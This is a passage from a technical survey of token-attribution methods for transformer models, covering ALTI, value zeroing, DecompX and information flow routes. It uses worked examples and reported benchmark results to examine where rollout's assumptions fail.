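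$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - z_{ij} \rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - z_{ik} \rVert_1\bigr)}.$$

In the example, $y$ has an L1 norm of 5, and the three vectors lie at L1 distances of 1, 4 and 5 from it. Subtracting the distances from 5 gives 4, 1 and 0, and dividing by their total gives contributions of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A vector contributes zero if its distance from $y$ is at least the norm of $y$. ALTI includes the first LayerNorm but not the MLP. It multiplies the resulting matrices across layers without adding an identity matrix, because each token's own vector already includes the residual.

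**Value zeroing**, used by Mohebbi and colleagues, measures how much position $i$ depends on token $j$ by setting $j$'s value vector to zero in every head and recomputing the layer. The queries and keys are unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. The dependence is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the layer's original and recomputed outputs at $i$. The recomputation includes both LayerNorms and the MLP, which the other two rules can only approximate or omit.

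Deleting the token from the layer's input would be a less precise test because it would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights between all positions.

The last column of the table shows a simplified version for the three vectors, without the residual, LayerNorm or MLP. Removing $z_1$ leaves (0, 1), at a cosine distance of 0.445 from $y$. Removing $z_2$ leaves (2, 2), which points in nearly the same direction as $y$, at a distance of only 0.019. Removing $z_3$ leaves (4, 1), at a distance of 0.058. The second and third tokens swap ranks compared with ALTI. Cosine distance ignores length, so a token that only makes the output longer gets almost no credit.

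Value zeroing takes more computation than the other two because it reruns each layer once for each token, which adds up to roughly one extra forward pass per token.

### How the rules performed on encoders

In 2022, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà tested ALTI on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Their main measure was comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted class's probability when they removed the top-ranked tokens, up to half of the text, so higher is better. The table gives the results for BERT, with a verb-number task like Abnar and Zuidema's in the last column.

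| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |

ALTI also had the highest comprehensiveness on all four datasets for the other two models. The second measure, sufficiency, is the fall in probability when only the top-ranked tokens remain, so lower is better. On SST-2, sufficiency was 0.044 for ALTI, 0.084 for integrated gradients and 0.270 for rollout.

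In an ablation, almost all of BERT's improvement came from measuring closeness to the sum instead of length. Its comprehensiveness on SST-2 was 0.134 with lengths, 0.300 with closeness measured by Euclidean distance, and 0.317 with closeness measured by L1 distance. The choice of distance mattered more in RoBERTa, where the three figures were 0.168, 0.230 and 0.269.

The length baseline in this ablation included only the first LayerNorm, a combination that had failed badly in the GlobEnc tests. Some of ALTI's lead over the baseline may come from the missing second LayerNorm. But ALTI also clearly beat GlobEnc, which includes both LayerNorms, and adding the second one to ALTI made almost no difference.

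Ferrando and colleagues also compared explanations across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. After training on SST-2, such models give nearly the same predictions, so their explanations should agree. For each pair of models, the researchers listed each model's top-ranked quarter of the tokens, then divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. If each list has five tokens and they share four, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. ALTI's explanations agreed more than those of the gradient methods, both by this measure and by Spearman correlation. This is only weak support for ALTI, because a method that ranked tokens by position would agree perfectly across all ten models.

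ALTI's developers acknowledge two limits. The method stops at the last layer's vector, before the classifier, so, like plain rollout, it cannot give separate scores for each class. The evidence for its faithfulness comes only from deleting words, which produces texts unlike those the model saw in training.

A later comparison by Mohebbi and colleagues was less favourable to ALTI. They used sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of a hidden one, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" with "do" hidden. They combined each method's scores across layers by rollout and correlated the combined scores with the effects of blanking out each input token.

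| Method | BERT as pretrained | BERT fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Length, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing had the highest correlation, but none of the correlations is high. This may be partly because only one word matters in these sentences, so the ranking of the others is mostly noise. ALTI did no better than simple lengths in the pretrained model. GlobEnc had agreed closely with gradients on film reviews, but here it was unrelated to the effects of blanking out tokens. Although the tasks differ, this contrast is a good reason not to treat agreement with gradients as a measure of faithfulness.

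### ALTI+ and hallucinated translations

Translation models usually have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer contains self-attention, which reads the translation so far (the target prefix), and cross-attention, which reads the encoder's output. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) extends ALTI to this design with ALTI+, a method that divides the credit for each prediction between the source sentence and the target prefix.

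In each decoder layer, the ALTI rule assigns a share to every encoder vector that cross-attention reads and another to the residual connection, which carries what self-attention gathered from the prefix. ALTI+ divides the residual's share among the prefix tokens in proportion to their self-attention contributions, then combines the layers as rollout does. For example, suppose the second decoder layer takes 0.4 directly from the source and 0.6 from prefix positions, and the vectors at those positions got half their content from the source in the first layer. The source's total share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the prefix's is 0.3.

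Ferrando and colleagues first compared the cross-attention contributions with human word alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs. The alignment error rate was 47.7% for attention weights, 41.4% for vector lengths and 38.8% for the ALTI rule. Like other tests against human judgement, this does not prove faithfulness. Much of the improvement came from the token that ends the source sentence, which received a lot of attention but contributed almost nothing. In most layers, the residual connection's share was larger when this token received more attention. The model thus seems to use the token as a sink when it relies on the prefix instead of the source.

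A hallucinated translation is fluent but unrelated to the source sentence, so the source's share should fall. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown-word symbol into the prefix. They counted the result as a hallucination if its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, was at most 3 and the model's normal translation had scored at least 20. The source's share was much lower in the hallucinations.

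The source's share might help detect hallucinations without a reference translation, but the experiment did not measure how many hallucinations a threshold on that share would catch or how many good translations it would flag. All of the hallucinations came from tampering with the prefix, which may itself have shifted the shares. In a multilingual model, the source's share was much lower for translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish, even without tampering, so a detector would probably need a separate threshold for each language pair.

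### Tests on recent decoders

The tests of ALTI and value zeroing described above used encoders or translation models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested a related score on four decoders with 7 or 8 billion parameters, among them Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They project each token's vector onto the output of the attention block:

$$c_j = \frac{y \cdot z_j}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

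For the three vectors above, the dot products with $y$ are 11, 3 and −1, and the squared length of $y$ is 13, so the contribution weights are 0.85, 0.23 and −0.08. They sum to one, and a negative weight means that the token's vector opposes the output. Each weight is the product of the attention weight, the relative length of the token's vector after the OV map, and the cosine of its angle with the output. Because $y$ is only what attention adds, one would still have to include the residual stream to put these weights on the edges of a layered graph.

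In each layer and head, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by the average absolute size of their contribution to later positions. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity on school-level mathematics problems and educational web pages. Perplexity rises as the model gives lower probability to the actual text. At every removal rate, contribution weights separated important tokens from unimportant ones better than attention weights did, with or without the vector's length. Plain attention weights did worst, so adding length improved the ranking, and adding direction improved it further. This supports ALTI's argument against using lengths alone.

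The main comparison did not include ALTI's own rule. It also left sinks in place, on the grounds that removing them harms the model more than their content would explain. This seems to conflict with the finding that zeroing the first token's value vector had little effect, though the two experiments used different models and ways of choosing tokens. More importantly, the main comparison deleted vectors inside the same layers where it had scored them. It therefore shows that contribution weights describe a single layer well, but not that multiplying them across layers would find the right input tokens.

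Jin and colleagues tested whether using the lengths of value vectors improved scores for input tokens in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, and found no benefit. They replaced the attention weights in RIFT, their best-path score, with weights based on these lengths. On the artificial retrieval tasks, the score's correlation with the effects of replacing tokens was 0.51 to 0.62, compared with 0.52 to 0.63 for plain attention. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, switching from plain attention to length-based weights lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.57 for Qwen3 and from 0.67 to 0.65 for Llama. They also tried weights based on how sensitive each vector was to the one it took information from, and these did no better on the two models tested.

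The two results may be compatible. Mudarisov and colleagues found that, apart from the sink, value vectors within a head have nearly the same length. Correcting for length would then mainly lower the sink's score and leave the ranking of the other tokens unchanged. In a decoder, no path from a later token can pass through the first one, so a sink there does not affect the best path from any other token. Length should matter more in rollout, where the sink takes up much of every row, and in BERT, where separators and punctuation can lie on the paths between other tokens. Jin and colleagues did not test a score that accounts for direction, such as ALTI's or contribution weights, so it remains open whether one would improve on plain attention in RIFT.

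## What is lost when vectors are reduced to shares

Each measured contribution describes one transfer in one layer. To combine layers, rollout and ALTI reduce each transferred vector to a single share and multiply the shares, so the final score can be wrong even if every share is right. This calculation relies on five assumptions about how a transformer mixes information, and each can fail separately.

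### The half-and-half split

In the three-token example, suppose attention supplies only 20% of each new vector, instead of the half that rollout assumes. The last token's rollout then changes from (0.215, 0.425, 0.36) to (0.07, 0.22, 0.71), which makes the last token itself the largest contributor instead of the second largest.

A share near 20% is realistic for BERT-base, where Kobayashi and colleagues measured an average of 18.8%. They attributed the low figure partly to the OV maps, which together shorten a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length, and partly to heads putting large weights on short vectors. The share averaged 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large, and it fell in deeper layers. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, it was 19% to 30% for masked words, which the model must predict from context, compared with 15% to 20% overall.

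Decoders show a similar decline with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the ratio of each block's output length to the residual stream's length in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school-level mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream grows as blocks add to it, and training discourages the large weights that later blocks would need to keep the ratio steady.

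Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that if later positions in a decoder attend to later tokens on the whole, lowering attention's share in any layer can only move rollout's weight towards recent tokens. They also proved that in an infinitely deep model, under further conditions on the weights, the rollout collapses onto the first token whenever the layers' attention shares add up to infinity, as they do with any constant share, even 5%. When they scaled the attention outputs of six models up or down, rollout with measured shares correctly predicted whether the influence of early and recent tokens would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons.

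Measuring the share therefore corrects average position profiles well, although the benefit varies by model. On Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, the distance between rollout and measured influence fell from 0.60 to 0.04 in one Qwen3 model, but only from 0.15 to 0.14 in the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM.

The evidence for single texts comes from the GlobEnc tests on BERT classifiers, in which Modarressi and colleagues kept the attention weights and replaced only the fixed split with a measured one. The rollout's correlation with gradient × input rose from −0.24 to 0.19 on film reviews, from −0.05 to 0.27 on sentence pairs and from 0.13 to 0.53 on hate speech. These are large improvements, but agreement with gradients has proved a poor indicator of faithfulness.

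A better split can also improve the results only up to a point. If attention's share is very small and equal in all layers, paths with more than one jump carry almost no weight. Rollout then ranks the other tokens by the average attention they receive from the last position across the layers. Jin and colleagues tested this average, and it did significantly worse than RIFT on eight of nine datasets.

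### Proportional mixing

Multiplying shares assumes that whatever leaves a node carries its sources in the same proportions in which they entered. Suppose token $a$ has the vector (1, 0) and token $b$ has (0, 1). In the first layer, a middle position collects both and holds (1, 1), so each token has a share of one half. In the second layer, a head at the output position attends only to the middle position, and its OV map keeps the second entry and sets the first to zero:

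$$(1, 1)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (0, 1).$$

The middle position supplied everything the head delivers, so its share of the head's output is 1. Multiplying the shares gives $a$ and $b$ a half each. But $a$ actually contributes nothing, because with the attention weights fixed, the head would still deliver (0, 1) if we replaced $a$'s vector with (100, 0).

No scoring rule for single edges can prevent this error, because every share in the example is correct. The shares record how much of each token the middle position holds, but not in which directions, and the output of the next head's OV map depends on those directions.

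Attention heads in a transformer normally use only part of each vector. A head in BERT-base compresses a 768-entry vector to 64 entries before writing its output, so its OV map discards at least 704 of the 768 independent directions. This probably happens at "went" in the IOI sentence, where later heads use the copied information about "John" and not the verb. If that information made up 20% of the vector, multiplying shares would attribute 80% of a signal about "John" to "went".

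### Cancellation

A later block can erase what an earlier one wrote. Suppose the output position starts with its own vector, (3, 0). In the first layer, a head copies (0, 2) from token $a$, which makes the stream (3, 2). In the second layer, another head reads $a$ and writes (0, −2), so the stream returns to (3, 0) and contains nothing from $a$.

If we score by length, $a$ has a share of 2/5, or 0.4, in the first layer. In the second layer, the existing stream has a length of 3.61 and the erasing vector has a length of 2, so their shares are 0.64 and 0.36. The total for $a$ is 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36, or 0.61, so the erasure has increased its score from 0.4 to 0.61.

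ALTI avoids part of the error. The erasing vector is far from the final sum, so Ferrando and colleagues' rule sets its contribution to zero. The stream from the first layer then gets a share of 1, and $a$ keeps the 0.4 it had there. Allowing negative shares within each layer wouldn't fix this, because the erasing vector is perpendicular to the final sum and would still score zero. Signed scores can cancel properly if every vector is measured against the same fixed target, such as a token's logit.

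There is indirect evidence that erasure is common. Csordás, Manning and Potts also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it was added to. They interpret negative values as the layer erasing features and positive values as the layer strengthening them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, largely negative until the middle of the model, and then positive.

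Csordás and colleagues caution that this interpretation is less certain because models may store many features in overlapping directions. The measure can also miss a new feature if the layer erases another feature while writing it. We cannot tell from a negative average which token's information the layer removed.

The measured split that Herasimchyk and colleagues use responds to cancellation. If the stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1, attention's share is 0.09 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they point in opposite directions. But this share is one number for the whole layer, so it cannot lower the score of the particular token whose information was cancelled.

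### Frozen attention

Some tokens matter because they determine where a head attends. Suppose a prompt contains the records "river: M" and "lake: Q" and ends with a request for the value of "river". A head at the last position puts a weight of 0.9 on "M" and 0.1 on "Q". At full weight, the vector from "M" would add 5 to the logit of "M", so the head adds 4.5. If the request were for the value of "lake" instead, the weights would swap and the head would add only 0.5.

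Replacing "river" in the question thus lowers the logit by 4. With frozen attention, the entire 4.5 is attributed to the token "M", and the question word receives no credit through this head.

The change in a head's output can be separated into two parts. If $P$ is the matrix of attention weights and $V$ the matrix of value vectors, then for small changes

$$\delta(PV) = (\delta P)\,V + P\,(\delta V).$$

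The first term is the change in routing, which frozen attention leaves out, and the second is the change in content. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) tested which term mattered more for predicting how three models respond to internal changes. On prompts about binding (keeping track of which items belong together), updating the routing term gave the lower error in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, while updating the content term gave the lower error in Llama 3.2. The differences were small in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, so the test does not show that one term matters more in all models.

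In other cases, routing hardly matters. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how a model assembles a word that the tokeniser splits into pieces. Three heads in an early layer carried much of the information from the first piece, and patching their value vectors accounted for almost the whole effect. Patching queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing, so freezing attention would lose little here.

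Passing credit back through the queries and keys fixes this. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how AttnLRP does it. AttnLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the logit and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. Where an attention weight multiplies a value vector, AttnLRP gives half of the credit to each. In the example, 2.25 goes to the content of "M" and 2.25 to the attention weight. The attention weight's half continues through the softmax to the query and key, where "river" can receive some of it.

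The equal division is a convention, and the softmax step does not preserve the total credit. Still, AttnLRP outperformed the frozen version of LRP in its developers' tests. UNPACK, described below, also traces query and key inputs.

### The MLP

The vector that an MLP receives usually holds information from several tokens, and the MLP can combine this information in ways that no sum of separate effects reproduces. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two tokens and both equal 1. The output is 1, and removing either token reduces it to 0. Each token therefore seems responsible for the whole output, and the two effects add up to twice the output.

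ALTI and GlobEnc leave out the MLP's output, so tokens keep roughly the shares they had before the MLP, even if its neurons responded to only one token. ALTI-Logit, a later version of ALTI that explains a single logit, treats each MLP's output as a separate term but, as Arras and colleagues point out, does not trace that term any further back. If the MLPs at the last position contribute 6 to a logit of 10, only the remaining 4 is divided among the input tokens.

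### DecompX

DecompX repairs several of these faults by keeping the vectors until the end. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write the vector at every position as a sum with one part for each input token:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}.$$

At the input, position $i$ holds only its own token, so all other parts are zero. Each layer then updates the parts in four steps.

1. **Attention.** The part from token $k$ passes through the OV maps with the attention weights frozen, and the results are added over heads and positions: $z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, x_{j \leftarrow k} W^h_{OV}$.
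2. **Residual and LayerNorm.** The old part $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is added to the new one. LayerNorm uses the divisor from the actual forward pass, as in the single-layer decomposition.
3. **MLP.** The two matrices apply to each part separately. Between them, a straight line replaces the activation function.
4. **Second residual and LayerNorm.** These work as in step 2.

After the last layer, the parts at CLS pass through the classifier, whose activation function is handled the same way. This gives each token a positive or negative score for each class.

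In the proportional-mixing example, the part from $a$ is (1, 0) at the middle position, and the OV map turns it into (0, 0). In the cancellation example, (0, 2) and (0, −2) add up to zero. Both results are correct. The residual is added directly, so no assumption about its share is needed. Attention is still frozen, so a token that only affects a head's attention pattern gets no credit.

The bias vectors that the model adds in each layer do not belong to any token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of its dot product with each token's part. The tokens' scores for a class then add up exactly to its logit.

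#### A straight line for each neuron

For a neuron with total input $\zeta$ and activation function $f$, DecompX multiplies every token's part by the same slope,

$$\theta = \frac{f(\zeta)}{\zeta}.$$

This is the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's operating point. The parts therefore still add up to the true output, but so would the parts from many other ways of dividing it.

In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) carry vectors through decoders in the same way but use the activation function's tangent at the actual input. A tangent usually misses the origin, so they assign the leftover constant, together with the model's biases, to a separate bias term. The two slopes are identical for ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, but they can differ even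 in sign for GELU, the smoother function that BERT uses.

Suppose token $a$ supplies 1 to a GELU neuron and token $b$ supplies −2. The input is −1 and the output is −0.16.

| Token | Input to the neuron | DecompX | Oh and Schuler | Effect of adding the token to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| $b$ | −2 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −1.00 |

DecompX has the wrong sign for $a$, and the tangent has the wrong sign for $b$. In both decompositions the terms add up exactly to the output, but neither gives the effect of removing a token. Such errors may partly cancel over thousands of neurons, so only tests on real models can show how much they matter.

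Oh and Schuler score a context token by subtracting its contribution from the logits and measuring how much the log-probability of the next word falls. In a 125-million-parameter OPT model, this score correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients. The correlation with attention was highest in the first layer, before information from different tokens has mixed. By this score, context words that often occur with the predicted word mattered most.

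#### Results

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT classifiers by masking the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell on average, where a larger fall is better.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | MNLI (inference) | QNLI (questions) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the MLP | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
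| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without the MLP | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX clearly outperformed the other methods on all four datasets. When the classifier was given only the 10% of tokens in the film reviews that DecompX ranked highest, its accuracy fell by 2.6 points from 92.9%. The drop was 7.3 points with the next best vector-based method and 15.6 with the best gradient-based one. Including the MLP helped on three datasets and made no difference on QNLI. Dividing the biases hardly changed the ranking.

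The last row is the most informative about shares. Without the classifier, DecompX scores a token by the length of its final part at CLS. It then differs from GlobEnc with the MLP mainly in carrying vectors between layers instead of multiplying shares. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that reducing vectors between layers loses information. This fits the results on three datasets, where carrying vectors did better by 0.03 to 0.06, but not on SST-2, where it did worse.

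Most of DecompX's lead therefore comes from passing the parts through the classifier, which relates them to the predicted class. The comparison favours DecompX because the masking test measures the probability of one class, and ALTI and GlobEnc don't take the class into account. But DecompX can use the classifier only because it still has vectors at the last layer, while a rollout has only shares, which can't be passed through the classifier.

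Value zeroing did poorly in the same kind of test on RoBERTa, although in its developers' experiments it had the highest correlation with the effects of blanking out single tokens. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the earlier test. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective may leave the prediction unchanged because the other remains, so both would appear unimportant in a test that removes one token at a time. This objection also applies to the single-token replacements used to test RIFT. The DecompX experiments covered only English text classification with BERT and RoBERTa, because the team lacked the computing resources to test larger models such as GPT-2.

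#### The extra cost

For $n$ tokens, DecompX stores $n$ vectors at each position instead of one. With 500 tokens in BERT-base, that is 192 million numbers per layer instead of 384,000. The OV maps and the MLP process every vector, so DecompX takes roughly as much computation as $n$ forward passes. A causal mask would halve this, since no position holds vectors from later tokens. Replacing each token once and rerunning the model takes about as much computation and measures an effect directly, but DecompX gives scores for every class and position at once.

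Once the attention weights, LayerNorm divisors and slopes are fixed, every step is linear, so we can compute the token scores for a single logit by working backwards from it. This takes much less computation than propagating $n$ vectors forwards. The older form of LRP that Arras and colleagues describe does this in one backward pass. It fixes the same quantities, and its rule for activation functions is equivalent to using the slope $f(\zeta)/\zeta$. Its token scores should therefore equal those of DecompX, apart from the treatment of biases and a small term added for numerical stability.

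## Information flow routes: pruning the graph backwards from a prediction

Rollout, ALTI and DecompX all end with one score for each input token, so they don't show which layers and heads carried the information. The layered graph contains this detail, but even for a short sentence it has too many edges to inspect. Ferrando and Voita therefore cut the graph down to its information flow routes. They start from the final vector at the last position, keep the edges that supplied a sizeable share of it, and repeat this at the nodes those edges come from. This produces a subgraph for a single prediction, using one forward pass and no altered prompts.

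### How the search works

The graph has two nodes per token in each layer, one after the attention block and one after the MLP. The node after the MLP has two incoming edges from the same position's post-attention node, one for the residual connection and one for the MLP's output. The node after the attention block has an incoming edge from every position it can attend to, and the edge from its own position also includes the residual connection.

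Several heads can attend to the same position, so Ferrando and Voita divide each attention edge into sub-edges, one per head. The ALTI rule gives each sub-edge's vector, and the residual stream from before the block, a share based on how close it is to the sum of all these vectors. An edge's importance is the sum of its sub-edges' shares. In GPT-2 small, the last position of the 14-token IOI sentence receives 169 vectors in every attention block, one from each of the 12 heads for each of the 14 positions, plus the residual stream.

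The search itself needs only a threshold, $\tau$.

1. Put the last position's top node on a list.
2. For each node on the list, compute the importance of every edge that enters it.
3. Keep each edge whose importance is greater than $\tau$, and put the node at its lower end on a new list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new list until it is empty, which happens once the search has reached the input embeddings.

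We can try this on the three-token rollout example, which has no MLPs or separate heads, with a threshold of 0.2. In the top layer, the search drops the last position's edge of weight 0.05 to position 1 and keeps its edges of weight 0.35 and 0.6. In the layer below, it keeps both of position 2's edges and drops the edge of weight 0.1 from position 3 to position 1. It never reaches position 1's node in the middle of the graph, so it also drops that node's only edge, even though the edge has weight 1. Six of the nine edges remain, and they carry 0.89 of the rollout weight: 0.105 for the first token, 0.425 for the second and 0.36 for the third.

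At any threshold below 0.5, the search always continues past an MLP, because both of the MLP's edges lead to the same node and at least one has a share of 0.5 or more. So only the attention edges determine which positions belong to the routes.

In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita removed weak sub-edges before adding up the heads, and rescaled the remaining ones. The order of these steps can affect which edges are kept. If three heads each contribute 0.02 to a name's edge, the edge has an importance of 0.06 and passes a threshold of 0.04, but none of its sub-edges does. They noticed no significant difference in practice.

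### What a local threshold keeps and loses

The search keeps or drops each edge based on how much of the node it enters that edge supplies, regardless of how much that node matters to the prediction. Suppose the threshold is 0.04, and position X supplies 0.05 of the final node while position Y supplies 0.039. The search drops Y, then moves to X and keeps any edge that supplies more than 0.04 of it. If we multiply shares as rollout does, an edge that supplies 0.05 of X accounts for only 0.0025 of the final vector, about a sixteenth of what Y supplied.

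Small edges can also add up. If 30 positions each supply 0.02 of a node's input and the residual stream supplies the other 0.4, a threshold of 0.04 removes all 30 positions, which together supply 60% of the input. A model might well combine information this way when it classifies the tone of a long review. Because the shares at a node sum to one, no node can keep more than 24 edges at a threshold of 0.04, or 99 at 0.01, however long the prompt is.

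*DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, addresses the first problem. It scores each edge by multiplying the share that the edge supplies to a node by that node's influence on the target. In the case above, Y's edge scores 0.039 and the edge into X scores 0.0025, so Y's edge stays in the graph longer. In the three-token example, the edges from position 2 to position 1 and from position 3 to position 2 both have a weight of 0.3 in the lower layer, but their new scores are 0.105 and 0.18. Pruning nodes and then edges by such scores left about a tenth of the edges in *DifFRACT*'s graphs. The remaining attributions added up less accurately, and their average relative error rose by about 4 percentage points.

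When there are many small edges, it is better to keep a fixed fraction of the total edge weight. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies why language models fail on realistic benchmarks, offers this as an alternative to a fixed threshold. The method ranks the edges between two layers by weight and keeps the largest until they add up to the chosen fraction. If one edge has a weight of 0.4 and 30 others have 0.02 each, a fraction of 80% keeps the large edge and 20 small ones. Pruning each pair of layers separately can leave disconnected pieces, so a further step extracts the connected part of the graph. Ferrando and Voita's search doesn't need this step because it only visits nodes with a surviving path to the output.

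*SCAN* (2026), a method for editing what a model knows, combines a cumulative threshold with scores that include indirect effects. If the matrix $A$ holds the one-step attributions between nodes, $A^2$ holds those over two steps, and so on. When $A$ is small enough for the series to converge, the total is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

A node that sends information through many weak routes can score highly under this rule even if all its edges fall below a local threshold. However, the rule requires attributions for the whole graph, whereas the backward search computes them only for the nodes it visits.

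Ferrando and Voita used thresholds of 0.04 for pictures of single predictions, 0.03 for counting heads in GPT-2 small, and 0.01 for Llama 2 7B. They gave no rule for choosing a threshold. The threshold can determine whether a token appears in the graph. In the three-token example, a threshold of 0.3 removes every route to the first token, which has a rollout score of 0.215.

A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as a model gets more heads or a prompt gets longer. At the 100th position, an attention block in Llama 2 7B adds up 3,201 vectors with an average share of 0.0003, compared with 0.006 for the last position of the IOI sentence in GPT-2 small. MLPs pass the threshold more easily than heads because each MLP counts as a single edge. Ferrando and Voita suggest that attention and MLP edges could have separate thresholds, but didn't try this. A lower threshold is worth checking before concluding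 that a head missing from the routes played no part.

### Testing the routes on known circuits

Ferrando and Voita first checked whether the routes in GPT-2 small contained heads that patching had already found. They counted a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its sub-edges was in the routes, and calculated how often each head was active. On IOI sentences, the most active heads were largely those in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Ferrando and Voita showed this on a plot but did not measure the overlap. Several heads outside the circuit were also active on nearly every prompt.

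Ferrando and Voita removed these generic heads by subtracting each head's activity on sentences with three different names. The previous-token heads, which copy information from one position to the next, were also about equally active on both sets of sentences. Yet they belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, because later heads use the copied information to detect the repeated name. How often a head is active doesn't show what it writes, so subtracting frequencies can hide heads that are necessary for the task.

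The same issue affects their results on the greater-than task, in which the model should continue a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found a circuit for this task by patching in activations from prompts whose first year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the heads in this circuit were just as active on the "01" prompts as on the original ones. When they used "00" instead, the heads that seem to do the comparison became less important.

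Their explanation is that a number above "01" still requires a comparison, since "00" would be wrong. They concluded that patching is fragile because its results depend on the altered prompt. The results do depend on it, but their experiment doesn't show that the patched circuit was wrong. A head can attend to the year in both prompts and write a different vector each time, a difference that patching detects and a count of active heads misses.

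The routes for both tasks were similar in OPT-125m, another model with the same number of layers and heads. Mueller and colleagues class the method as non-causal because it never changes anything inside the model, so overlap with a known circuit is only indirect evidence that the routes matter.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, tested a similar backward search by intervention. They scored each edge by the attention weight times the length of the value vector, and kept the 15 highest-scoring edges into the last position. They repeated this from the positions those edges came from, for four steps in all, ignoring the start token and each position's attention to itself. They then set the attention weights on the kept edges to zero, rescaled the others, and measured how far the correct answer's score fell. They compared this with the effect of removing ten random sets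 of edges of the same size. The tasks were IOI and induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern, such as "The cat sat. The cat" with "sat". They used 100 prompts for each combination of task and model.

| Task | Model | Edges removed | Fall in score | Fall with random edges | Prompts where random edges did at least as much damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | GPT-2 small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
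| Induction | GPT-2 medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction | Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

In GPT-2 small, a 14-token prompt has more than 11,000 edges of this kind, so the search found a small set that the model relies on. But the comparison makes the method look better than it is, because most edges carry almost no attention, and removing a random set takes away far less attention than removing the selected one. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that this difference explains part of the gap and that they have not measured how much. A fairer test would compare the routes with random edges that carry the same total attention.

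The search also recovered only part of the known circuits. On induction in GPT-2 small, it almost always included certain known heads in layers 4 and 5, but included later heads only sometimes. The result held when the search kept at least ten edges per step, but became unreliable with five. A strict score threshold lost all of the signal, as we would expect from the local analysis. Using only the early layers kept most of the effect, while using only the late ones failed.

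### What the routes showed in Llama 2 and later models

Information flow routes can be computed for any text, whereas patching needs a pair of prompts that differ in the right way, which limits it to tasks researchers have designed. Ferrando and Voita computed the routes for Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on 1,000 sentences of web text. For each token, they listed the importance of every head and MLP block, then plotted the lists on a map that places similar ones close together.

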